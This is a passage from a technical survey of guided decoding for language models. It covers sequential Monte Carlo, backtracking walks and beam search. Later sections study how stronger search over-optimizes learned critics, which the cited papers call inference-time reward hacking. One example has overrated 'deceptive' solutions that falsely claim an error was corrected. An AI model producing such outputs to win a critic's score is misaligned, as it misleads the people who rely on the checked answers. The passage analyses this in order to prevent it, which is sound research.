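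The bound can also be far too pessimistic. In some of Golowich and colleagues' experiments, the chi-squared divergence was much larger than the number of particles, so the bound gave no guarantee, yet SMC still used the critic effectively.

SMC may need many particles even with a perfect critic. Suppose the generator adds 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step, and every 1 doubles the score. Under the tilted distribution, each digit is 1 with probability 2/3. SMC produces a 1 with probability 0.5 with one particle, 0.627 with four and 0.662 with 32. It falls short because the generator proposes digits without using the critic, and sometimes all the particles draw a 0. The shortfall is about $0.15/N$ per step, so over $H$ steps the expected number of 1s is too low by about $0.15H/N$. The standard deviation of that number grows only as $\sqrt H$, so $N$ must grow at least in proportion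 to $\sqrt H$ to keep the error small relative to this variation. Token-level guidance with the same critic would be exact with a single prefix.

Golowich and colleagues fix this by accepting each proposed extension with probability proportional to its weight until they have $N$ acceptances. With an exact critic, one particle is then enough. They prove that with an inexact critic, any method of this kind needs more particles as the sequence gets longer, unless it looks ahead before deciding which prefixes to keep. The number they prove necessary grows very slowly, roughly as $\log H/\log\log H$, and is far below the number they prove sufficient.

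### Does the theory predict results?

Golowich and colleagues tested the theory on a task with a known target distribution. They used one small language model with two prompts, treating its output under the first prompt as the generator's distribution and its output under the second as the target. The exact score of any prefix is then the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts. With 32 particles, SMC's sampling error was larger when the text from the two prompts differed more, as the role of coverage in the theory suggests. In another test, they kept the target fixed and made the critic's early scores favour a different writing style, such as that of a news article. Less accurate critics led to larger errors, as the theory predicted.

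The next experiment tested mathematics, using a small Qwen2.5 generator and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. Both SMC and best-of-N produced 32 solutions and returned the one with the highest score. Across 100 trials per problem, SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of the MATH500 problems, with a similar pattern on the AIME. This problem-by-problem comparison is more informative than a higher average, which could hide large losses on some problems.

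The critic's measured error did not predict accuracy on mathematics. Golowich and colleagues took ten MATH500 problems and varied how sharply the critic's scores separated good prefixes from bad ones. Accuracy was often higher when the chi-squared divergence from the correct distribution was larger. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also remove some correct ones. In the divisibility example, sharpening could raise the odds in favour of "but" from 4:1 to 16:1. This would remove most of the solutions that recover after "so", which doesn't matter to someone who needs only one right answer.

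Ten problems are too few for a firm conclusion. The test also used rescaled versions of a single critic rather than critics with different training, so a better-trained critic might still help.

### A walk that can delete tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues take a different approach with VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It keeps only one prefix, and at each step it either adds a token or deletes the last one. The possible moves from $y_{1:i}$ have these weights:

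$$\text{add token } z:\; P(z\mid y_{1:i})\,\hat W(y_{1:i},z)\qquad\qquad \text{delete } y_i:\; \hat W(y_{1:i})$$

VGB picks a move with probability proportional to its weight. The weights for adding a token are the same as in token-level guidance, so the option to delete is the only change. (The version in the proofs also stays where it is half the time, a technical device that ensures convergence.)

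If the critic is exact, the weights for adding a token sum to $\hat W(y_{1:i})$, which is also the weight for deleting the last token, so VGB deletes half the time. If the critic instead gives "so" a score of 0.4 rather than 0.2 but scores its continuations correctly, the weight for deleting "so" is 0.4 and the weights for continuing add up to 0.2, so VGB deletes it two thirds of the time. Overrating a token makes VGB too likely to add it, but also more likely to delete it afterward.

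Multiplying each move's weight by the generator's probability of the current prefix shows why the finished outputs follow the right distribution. Adding $y_i$ to $y_{1:i-1}$ and deleting it again then both have weight $P(y_{1:i})\,\hat W(y_{1:i})$. Because the two directions balance, the walk visits each prefix, in the long run, in proportion to the total of these weights over the moves that lead away from it. A finished output has only one such move, back to its parent, with weight $P(y)\,\hat W(y)$. If the final scores are exact, this is proportional to the tilted distribution. Wrong intermediate scores change how long the walk spends on unfinished text, but not the relative frequencies of the finished outputs. The idea comes from a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum devised in 1989 to turn approximate counts of a problem's solutions into random samples of them.

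### The price of backtracking

With an exact critic, the prefix is as likely to shrink as to grow, so the walk takes on the order of $H^2$ steps to cover a distance of $H$. Rohatgi and colleagues' first theorem covers a critic whose intermediate scores are all within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth and whose scores for finished outputs are exact. The walk then gets as close as desired to the tilted distribution in about $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. If intermediate scores can be wrong by a factor of 2, this multiplies the number of steps by 16.

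The walk may stop at an unfinished prefix, so producing a finished output may take on the order of $H$ runs, or about $H^3$ steps in total. Making the walk spend more time at finished outputs reduces the total to about $H^2$. For 50 tokens, this is on the order of 2,500 steps, compared with 50 for token-level guidance.

A learned critic is unlikely to be accurate on every prefix, so the second theorem assumes only that $\hat W/W$ and $W/\hat W$ are both at most $1+\varepsilon$ on average over the target's prefixes, and it doesn't require exact final scores. But the number of steps rises to about $H^5$, and the guarantee is much weaker. For all but a fraction $\delta$ of the target's outputs, VGB's probability is lower than the target's by a factor of at most $48H(1+\varepsilon)^2/\delta$. For $H=50$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, that factor is 96,000.

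Ordinary training doesn't guarantee even the second assumption. Regression on rollouts makes the critic accurate on average over the generator's outputs, but the target's prefixes may be very rare among those outputs. A small absolute error isn't enough either. In the earlier example, where only 20 heads in a row succeed, a critic that scores every prefix of up to ten tosses as zero is never wrong by more than 0.001 on those prefixes, but it provides no guidance for the first half of the sequence.

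### Brackets, test cases and a missing letter

Rohatgi and colleagues tested a faster version of VGB that stops at the first finished output, which can bias the output distribution. In one task, a small language model had to complete sequences of round and square brackets so that they balanced. Its training data was mostly square brackets, and it rarely gave a correct completion for the test prefix, which contained 16 round brackets. The table shows results from 3,000 attempts per method, using a critic trained on 10,000 rollouts. Each token added or deleted counts as a step, including tokens in rejected blocks.

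| Method | Average steps | Correct | Different correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-level guidance | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates for every token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 blocks of 8 tokens | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

VGB's answers were both accurate and varied, whereas always keeping the best candidate token was slightly more accurate but gave only 18 different answers. Momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, saved most of the steps. But because software can easily check whether brackets balance, token-level guidance can be repeated until it succeeds. That would take about 29 steps per correct output, compared with about 420 for VGB, so backtracking is an inefficient way to get just one correct answer.

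A second test measured how closely the positions of the opening brackets matched the target distribution. It used 12 prefixes and exact final scores, so every output was correct. VGB was closer to the target than token-level guidance on all 12 prefixes, with an average error of 0.25 compared with 0.39, but VGB with momentum lost this advantage. VGB took about 420 steps on average, modestly fewer than the 600 for blind sampling, which matches the target exactly.

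The gains were smaller still when a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the target distribution of test-case lengths better than token-level guidance did, with an error of 70 versus 92. But the share of distinct test cases was 37.4% for VGB and 37.0% for token-level guidance, a difference of about one standard error. Neither method was clearly better at matching the types of object in the test cases.

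VGB can also work without a trained critic. In another task, the same Qwen model had to write a sentence without the letter "e", and any text containing an "e" scored zero. Otherwise, the score rose by a fixed factor with each token, and that factor controls how often VGB backtracks. Token-level guidance with this score only blocks forbidden tokens, and it produced a sentence about buying "two hamburgars". VGB can delete the words that led to such a dead end. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent overall, and a larger language model gave them higher probabilities.

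### Many particles or one long walk

For long outputs, SMC and VGB differ in practice mainly in parallelism. SMC can extend all $N$ particles at once, so it needs only $H$ rounds but must hold $N$ prefixes in memory. VGB holds one prefix but needs on the order of $H^2$ sequential steps.

Golowich and colleagues describe a version of SMC that accepts a run's result with probability proportional to $\hat Z$ and otherwise starts again. This is a practical way to apply the weighting that makes SMC exact on average. If every score is within a constant factor of its true value, the number of particles needed grows roughly in proportion to $H$. The total work is then about $H^2$, as for VGB, but most of it can run in parallel.

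SMC has stronger guarantees than VGB when the critic is accurate only on average. In that case, ordinary SMC needs about $H^2$ particles, or $H^3$ steps in total, to get close to the target in total variation distance. VGB's second theorem needs about $H^5$ steps and gives a weaker guarantee, but it also covers inexact final scores. Neither method is a clear choice for finding a single right answer, because both use computation to reproduce the full variety of good outputs.

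### Consistency between steps

Zhu and Lu measure a critic's quality by its Bellman error, which compares each prefix's score with the average score of its continuations. In their analysis, these two numbers may differ by a factor of at most $1+\varepsilon$, and the score may rise or fall by a factor of at most $L$ at each step. They prove that token-level guidance has a total variation distance of at most $2H\varepsilon$ from the target. To reach a distance of $\delta$ with SMC, it is enough to have

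$$N\ge\frac{L^6\,H\,(1+\varepsilon)^{6(H-1)}}{2\delta}$$

particles. For 50 steps, $L=2$ and $\delta=0.1$, this is 16,000 particles if $\varepsilon=0$, about 5.4 million if $\varepsilon=0.02$, and more than $10^{16}$ if $\varepsilon=0.1$. The cost stays polynomial in the length only if $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/H$. Zhu and Lu also prove that some problems of this kind require exponential time if it doesn't, whatever the algorithm.

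This is consistent with the earlier theorems, which assume that each score's total error stays within a constant factor. A limit on the Bellman error alone lets small errors multiply. If every score is 2% too high relative to its continuations, the score of the bare prompt is 2.7 times too high after 50 steps and 20,000 times too high after 500. By contrast, a critic that overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10% has a Bellman error at every step, but no score is ever more than 10% from the truth.

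Zhu and Lu's limit on how far a score can fall also excludes right-or-wrong rewards, because a wrong answer's score falls to zero. Their results therefore apply better to preference scores than to mathematics problems.

Instead of backtracking, the decoder can generate a complete output with token-level guidance, calculate how much the guidance over- or underweighted it, and use this to decide whether it should replace the previous output. When the Bellman error is small, the number of complete outputs needed grows only logarithmically with the desired accuracy, and the total computation is comparable to VGB's.

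### The fastest way to a right answer

If any correct answer will do, how should a decoder backtrack? Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026), in *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, study an algorithm that can resume from any prefix it has already seen and wants to reach a target in as few steps as possible on average. Let $\text{OPT}(x)$ be the expected number of further steps from prefix $x$ under the best possible strategy. They prove that the following procedure is optimal:

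1. Start with the prompt as the current prefix.
2. Sample one extension of the current prefix.
3. If the extension has a lower OPT, make it the current prefix. Otherwise, discard it.
4. Repeat from step 2 until reaching the target.

The algorithm never has to go back more than one step. If the best plan after seeing a new extension were to return to an older prefix, the algorithm should already have been working from that prefix, since it was available before the extension appeared. The prefixes it visits form a central path with discarded extensions hanging off it, which explains the "caterpillar" in the title.

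Even this limited form of backtracking can save an exponential amount of work. For example, getting 20 heads in a row takes 40 tosses on average if the algorithm redoes only the tosses that land tails, compared with about a million attempts if it starts over after each tail.

The difficulty is knowing OPT. Azarmehr and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm still exists if each query returns OPT plus fresh random noise, because it can query the same prefix repeatedly and average out the errors. They also show that estimates within a small percentage of the truth can be useless if the errors follow the worst possible pattern. A trained critic usually returns the same score for the same prefix, so repeating the query doesn't help, and its errors may well be systematic.

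On the Game of 24, a variant of the algorithm solved 81% of puzzles using 15,300 tokens on average. Tree of Thoughts, an earlier method, solved 74% using 19,200 tokens when it kept five partial solutions at a time. The 81% is the better of two runs, so the true advantage may be smaller.

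## When stronger search makes outputs worse

Beam width, the number of particles and the N in best-of-N all determine how many candidates compete for selection. More candidates would usually help if the critic were exact, but with a learned critic, accuracy often rises as the search widens, then levels off or falls. Researchers call this over-optimization, which means selecting so strongly on a learned score that true quality stops rising or declines.

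When a search picks the highest of many noisy critic scores, it often picks a candidate that was scored too high by chance. It can also prune every prefix that would have led to a right answer, or find unusual text that the critic consistently overrates. These problems get worse as selection gets stronger. Token-level guidance also accumulates errors, even without a search.

### Selecting the luckiest candidate

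Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyse a pool of $n$ candidates of which exactly one is right. The critic's score for each candidate is its true quality plus a random error. The right candidate's quality is higher by $\Delta$, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest score among the wrong candidates then exceeds their true quality by about

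$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$$

on average, because the highest of many scores usually includes a large positive error. The right candidate has only one score and gets no such bonus. Setting the bonus equal to $\Delta$ and solving for $n$ gives what Dalal and colleagues call the largest useful pool:

$$\hat n=1+\exp\Big(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Dalal and colleagues expect a search with more than $\hat n$ candidates to do worse than no search. This threshold is about 2.6 candidates when $\Delta/\sigma$ is 1, 8.4 when it is 2, and 91 when it is 3, so a slightly better critic can support a much larger pool.

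That conclusion doesn't follow from their assumptions. When $\Delta/\sigma$ is 2, the right candidate gets the highest of 8 scores 71% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. With 100 candidates, far beyond the supposed limit, picking the highest score is right 32% of the time, compared with 1% for a random pick. If the errors are normally distributed with the same variance for all candidates, a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be right, so picking the highest can't be worse than picking at random.

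The model also assumes only one right candidate however large the pool is, so that candidate gets harder to pick out as the pool grows. A real generator produces right answers at a roughly constant rate, so larger pools tend to contain more of them. If that rate is 20% and $\Delta/\sigma$ is only 1, the highest-scoring candidate is right 38% of the time with 4 candidates, 56% with 16 and 74% with 100, although the formula gives a limit of 2.6. The formula roughly predicts when a single right candidate stops standing out, but it is little help in predicting when search becomes harmful.

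Stronger search lowers accuracy only if the critic's errors are tied to particular kinds of output. In the divisibility example, suppose 44% of solutions are right, 55% are wrong and score below the right ones, and 1% include a statement that the double counting has been corrected but still give 48 as the answer. If the critic scores that 1% above even the right solutions, best-of-N succeeds with probability $0.99^N-0.55^N$. This is 87% for four solutions and 92% for seven, but it falls to 53% for 64 and 8% for 256, because a large enough sample almost always includes a solution that the critic overrates.

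### Perplexity and a trained critic compared

Dalal and colleagues tested their theory on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. Their beam search kept $k$ prefixes and extended each in $k$ ways, giving $k^2$ candidates at every step. They scored candidates either by perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is under the generator, or with the Math-Shepherd process reward model. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

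| Generator | Perplexity, $k=1$ | Perplexity, $k=4$ | PRM, $k=1$ | PRM, $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

With $k=1$ there is no selection. Selecting by perplexity gave no benefit with Qwen and lowered the score by 5.4 points with Llama, while selecting by the PRM raised it by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The two declines had standard errors of about 3 points at $k=4$, so chance may account for part of them. If the declines are real, independent noise is a poor explanation, because perplexity favours predictable text, such as a step that repeats an earlier one, whether or not it is right.

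The results test the formula only loosely, because Dalal and colleagues never measured $\Delta$ or $\sigma$ and instead inferred the limits from the accuracy figures. They also tried no width above 4, since a single run on one subject already took about a week on an A100 GPU. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether, or at what width, the accuracy of PRM-guided search would start to decline.

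They advise comparing $k=2$ with $k=1$ on a small set of problems before running a wider search. They also suggest checking how close the top scores are. In one subject with perplexity scoring, the top two scores were within 0.1 of each other in 44% of selections. The small trial is the better test, because close scores may just mean that the candidates are equally good.

These results are also relevant to the likelihood-based beam search of He and colleagues, which avoids the reward model's errors during pruning but relies on a signal much like perplexity. That signal worked on matrix multiplication but may be much less reliable for reasoning in words.

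### Discarding every good prefix

If each round of a beam search has a 95% chance of keeping at least one good prefix, a 20-round search has only a 36% chance of ending with one. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured how much this harms results in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They compared beam search with repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions independently, by counting the problems for which each method produced at least one correct solution.

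The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter generators and two kinds of critic, one trained on copied final labels and the other on Math-Shepherd's step labels. Beam search generated eight candidates for every prefix it kept, so it produced roughly eight times as much text as repeated sampling for the same number of finished solutions.

When each method produced one solution, search was far ahead of repeated sampling, leading by more than 20 points on grade-school problems with the step-label critic. On those problems, repeated sampling had overtaken search by 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On the harder MATH problems, repeated sampling overtook search with the final-label critic at only 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

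The next table shows the advantage of search over repeated sampling on MATH, in points, for the DeepSeekMath generator. Level 5 problems are the hardest. For the last two columns, the training data contained no problems of the level tested.

| Critic and number of solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 4, unseen | Level 5, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final labels, 1 | 11.6 | 21.3 | 17.7 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 1.2 |
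| Final labels, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 | −25.8 | −32.8 |
| Step labels, 1 | 8.5 | 12.1 | 13.5 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| Step labels, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 | −46.1 | −39.1 |

Large searches did worst on the hard and unfamiliar problems, where efficient search would be most valuable. The step-label critic's losses may be partly due to poor data, since Yu and colleagues found that some steps in the dataset had no labels.

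To find the cause, they ran rollouts from the candidates at each step and called a prefix valid if any rollout reached the right answer. They did this for searches that used the final-label critic and kept 8 of 64 candidates. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the critic had rejected every valid prefix at some step. In the rest, the generator had not produced one.

Yu and colleagues then drew the eight survivors at random, slightly favoring those with higher scores. At their highest temperature, a candidate scoring 1 was about 10% more likely to be drawn than one scoring 0. Even so, the share of rounds that kept a valid prefix rose by 6.1 percentage points on MATH and by 11.2 on both sets of unseen problems. So eight nearly random prefixes were more likely to include a valid one than the critic's top eight. The top eight were probably similar to each other, so they often shared the same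 flaw.

This test covered individual rounds and doesn't show that the final answers improved. Sequential Monte Carlo softens pruning in a similar way, but it can still lose every good prefix.

One right solution among 32 is enough when software can identify it, as with formal proofs or programs that come with tests. It is less useful when the system must choose an answer itself, because it may choose a wrong one. Guided search can disappoint in this second case too. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, found that several kinds of tree search failed to beat best-of-N despite using more computation. Their test was small, with 23 problems, one 7-billion-parameter generator and the PRM released with it. They attribute the failure to the PRM's poor estimates of value, which became less reliable as solutions got longer.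 Best-of-N was less affected because it scored only complete solutions.

### Keeping prefixes that differ

If similar prefixes share the same errors, a search can protect itself by keeping prefixes that differ. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, choose the set of survivors $S$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i\in S}s_i-B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j\in S}K_{ij}}$$

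where $s_i$ is the critic's score for prefix $i$, $K_{ij}$ measures how similar prefixes $i$ and $j$ are, from 0 to 1, and $B$ sets the strength of the penalty. For two identical prefixes the square root is 2, and for two unrelated ones it is about 1.4. Joo and Klabjan prove that if the critic's error varies smoothly between similar prefixes, with $B$ limiting its size and variation, the penalty is the largest amount by which the critic could have overrated the whole set.

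On 500 MATH problems with a budget of 64, the penalty raised the accuracy of PRM-guided beam search from 76.6% to 78.8% for a small Qwen generator and from 66.4% to 70.2% for Phi-3.5-mini. Best-of-64 scored 76.8% with Qwen and 65.8% with Phi. Choosing the prefixes added less than 1% to the running time in the tests.

The paper's abstract reports a larger average improvement of 17% to 35%, but this figure is relative and depends heavily on the AIME. In one case, AIME accuracy rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, a gain of between two and three problems out of 30. The MATH gains of 0.6 to 4.4 points are better evidence.

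Joo and Klabjan also analyse how errors build up over a long search. Their proof assumes that the critic's errors shrink or stay the same as a solution progresses, because the outcome becomes clearer. This is plausible for an accurate critic, but Cinquin and colleagues observed the opposite. If errors grow with depth, long searches are even riskier than the proof implies.

### Exploiting the critic's flaws

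A critic learns mostly from ordinary outputs, but a strong search favours unusual ones. The classic study of this problem is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model instead and trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels. They optimised the proxy's score with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning. With enough optimisation, the gold score fell while the proxy's score kept improving. As KL divergence from the original generator grew, reinforcement learning both improved and over-optimised more slowly than best-of-N. Larger generators gained less from optimisation but over-optimised about as much.

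More training data raises the peak only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached with each. This peak rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Using 500 times as much data increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall with a bound on regret, the gap between the expected reward of best-of-N and that of a better decoder $\pi^*$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

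$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C}{N}+\sqrt{N\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary outputs. $C$ is the average of $\pi^*(y)/P(y)$ over outputs of $\pi^*$, which is an average version of whole-sequence coverage. The first term falls as $N$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good output. The second term rises because best-of-N can make any output up to $N$ times more likely, so the mean squared error on the selected outputs can be $N$ times larger.

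In the example with one deceptive solution in a hundred, $\varepsilon^2$ is about 0.01. For $N=4$, the bound's second term is 0.2 and the chance of selecting a deceptive solution is 4%. For $N=64$, the term is 0.8 and the chance is 47%. The bound is pessimistic here, but Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the loss does grow in proportion to $\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe the rise and fall of true reward as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-N. The fall can't be inevitable for every imperfect critic, since accuracy keeps rising in the example with independent noise. Their HedgeTune algorithm finds the setting where true reward peaks, but any algorithm needs some reliable information about true quality to do this.

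### When a guided search falls below a single sample

Searching over prefixes gives the critic's errors more chances to affect the output. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that PRM-guided beam search was better on hard questions and with small budgets, and best-of-N on easy questions and with large budgets. They interpreted beam search's losses on easy questions as a sign that it was exploiting the PRM. The generator is usually right on these questions, so the critic's errors can do more harm than its guidance can do good. By choosing the method according to difficulty, they nearly beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation.

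This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that search did worst on hard problems. Their large losses came from runs with 32 finished solutions, which they counted as successes if any solution was right. With only one solution, search helped at every level of difficulty.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), by Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, gives a clearer case of harmful search. They guided a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained to score steps in mathematics. Beam search raised accuracy on MATH from 70.6% for a single sample to 77.4%, while generating about 34 times as many tokens per problem. But it lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 44.8% on science questions, from 35.1% to 31.1% on common-sense questions, and from 44.2% to 38.0% on logic puzzles.

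The unfamiliar subjects are only part of the explanation. Fadeeva and colleagues trained a second critic to predict the chance that a prefix would lead to a correct answer, starting from the same PRM and again using mathematics problems. With this critic, beam search scored 64.8%, 49.9% and 55.0% on the same three tasks, well above the scores for a single sample.

The difference probably comes from what each critic rewards. The PRM may give a high score to a step that correctly restates the question but makes no progress, and a search that maximizes step scores then selects one such step after another.

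### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

One remedy is to trust high scores less. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, Inference-Time Pessimism, aims to sample from

$$\pi(y)=P(y)\,\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\}$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. An output's weight grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds $\lambda$, whereas in the tilted distribution it grows exponentially. This rule maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence from the generator, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does.

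In the example with deceptive solutions, suppose the critic scores wrong solutions 0, right ones 0.9 and deceptive ones 1. With $\beta=0.02$, the linear rule picks a right solution 93% of the time. The tilted distribution does so only 23% of the time, because the 0.1 difference in score multiplies the odds of a deceptive solution relative to a right one by $e^5$, or about 150.

The algorithm draws $N$ outputs, estimates $\lambda$ from them, and then accepts or rejects outputs to match the formula. Drawing more outputs makes the match more accurate but doesn't strengthen selection for high reward-model scores. In best-of-N, by contrast, $N$ sets both the amount of computation and the strength of selection. Huang and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, their method's regret matches the lowest that any algorithm can guarantee given the reward model's error. Best-of-N can have higher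 regret than this, even with the ideal $N$.

The experimental gains were less consistent. With Phi-3-Mini as the generator and 8,192 samples per question, best-of-N with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy on grade-school maths by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. Across three benchmarks and four reward models, the pessimistic method did better in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The paper used the best $\beta$ for each comparison but fixed best-of-N at 8,192 samples, which favours the pessimistic method.

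Huang and colleagues suggest that the differences are small because every answer is either right or wrong. In that case, their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is already close to optimal. Pessimism should have a larger advantage when quality varies by degrees.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call this approach too conservative, because it holds back good outputs that are only slightly unusual. (Block is also an author of the earlier paper.) They penalise each output according to how unfamiliar it looks:

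1. Sample ordinary responses from the generator.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for these responses.
3. When scoring a new response, measure the network's prediction error.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the reward, and select the response with the highest result.

The small network has learned to predict features only for ordinary responses, so a large error suggests that the response is unusual and its reward unreliable. The table shows accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator at the best $N$ and at $N=512$. The small network was trained only on responses to GSM8K, the grade-school math problems. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of varied reasoning tasks.

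| Selection by | GSM8K, best $N$ | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best $N$ | MATH-500, 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best $N$ | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On BIG-Bench Hard, selecting the best of 512 responses by reward alone gave almost no correct answers. The penalty prevented much of this loss in accuracy, but ignoring the reward model worked even better, both there and on MATH-500. So on unfamiliar tasks, these results are mainly evidence against this reward model, which is old and has 1.4 billion parameters. The GSM8K results are better evidence for combining the two signals.

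Both pessimistic methods score complete outputs. A prefix critic could apply a similar penalty at every step, but an unfinished solution may look unfamiliar only because the problem is hard. If the search pruned that solution, it could not recover it later.

### Retraining the critic on guided outputs

A critic could instead learn about the unusual prefixes that guidance produces. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, use a procedure called iterative value refinement:

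1. Sample several outputs per prompt from the unguided generator, and label them with a reward model.
2. Train a critic by copying each reward to all prefixes of that output.
3. Guide the generator with this critic, and collect and label new outputs.
4. Train the critic on the new outputs, and repeat if necessary.

The generator's weights don't change. In their experiments, the researchers sampled four outputs per prompt and trained the critic twice.

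The second round changes the range of prefixes and also trains the critic to predict the reward of the guided decoder rather than that of the unguided generator. In the A/B example, A always earns 0.5, while B succeeds 40% of the time without guidance and 97% of the time with it. Retraining on guided outputs therefore switches the critic's higher score from A to B. With the retrained critic and a guidance strength of 4, the decoder would pick B 87% of the time. This is more than the tilted distribution's 75% because the new scores include the benefit of later guidance but no penalty for the KL divergence it adds.

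The paper reports that its method achieved higher rewards than ARGS, FUDGE and Value Augmented Sampling on summaries, dialogue and general instructions. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the method's outputs to those of the unguided generator 77.5% of the time. These results show that the complete system works, but they don't separate the effect of retraining from that of guidance.

Retraining on new outputs can correct the critic only where their labels are reliable. If the reward model scores confidently worded nonsense too highly, each round of retraining trains the critic to do the same. Retraining is therefore more promising when software can check the answers, as in mathematics, than when another learned model supplies the rewards.

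### Combining guidance with a vote

Fadeeva and colleagues' method, verifier-guided self-consistency, combines a vote, which limits the damage from a single overrated solution, with random rather than greedy selection. It generates five solutions independently, each as follows:

1. Sample one next step from the generator.
2. Score it with both critics: the probability $V$ that the step is correct and the probability $\hat Q$ that the new prefix will lead to a right answer.
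3. Accept the step with probability $(V\hat Q)^\alpha$, and otherwise sample another.
4. After five rejections, choose one of the five at random, favouring those with higher scores.

The final answer is the most common one among the five solutions. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much weight the critics' scores get. At $\alpha=10$, a step with a combined score of 0.9 has a 35% chance of acceptance, and one with a score of 0.7 has a 3% chance. The method never uses these scores to choose between solutions, so one overrated prefix can't displace the rest.

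The table compares methods on five benchmarks, two in mathematics and one each in science, common sense and logic. The beam searches kept five prefixes and considered five extensions of each. The last two columns give figures per MATH problem.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated | Estimated computation (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 47.9 | 587 | 2 |
| Majority vote of 25 | 56.2 | 14,778 | 45 |
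| Vote of 25, weighted by the PRM | 59.4 | 14,791 | 253 |
| Beam search with step scores | 46.0 | 19,837 | 339 |
| Beam search with success scores | 58.7 | 12,337 | 211 |
| The same beam search with a vote | 60.7 | 12,639 | 217 |
| Twisted SMC | 57.5 | 15,045 | 288 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency, $\alpha=10$ | 63.1 | 15,179 | 290 |

The new method was 2.4 points ahead of the best beam search but used about a third more computation. Its setting of $\alpha=10$ was also the best of four tried on the same benchmarks. Settings of 5 and 20 still beat every other method, scoring 61.9% and 62.5%, but $\alpha=1$ scored only 59.5%.

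Much of the gain seems to come from how the method uses the scores. Using both critics gave 63.1% at $\alpha=10$, only slightly more than the PRM alone (61.8%) or the success critic alone (62.4%). Yet beam search guided by the same PRM alone was less accurate than a single sample. Adding a vote to that beam search raised its average from 46.0% to 57.0%, so voting accounts for a large part of the difference.

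Fadeeva and colleagues also increased the budget on subsets of 100 problems per benchmark. Beam search with step scores remained competitive on MATH, which is in the PRM's domain. Its accuracy began to fall at about five prefixes with five extensions each on olympiad problems, and at about three prefixes with three extensions each on science questions. Verifier-guided self-consistency stayed among the best methods at nearly every budget. But it still depends on its critics. With a different family of critics, guidance helped less on common-sense questions than on mathematics and logic.

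## Guiding generators of images, robot actions and recommendations

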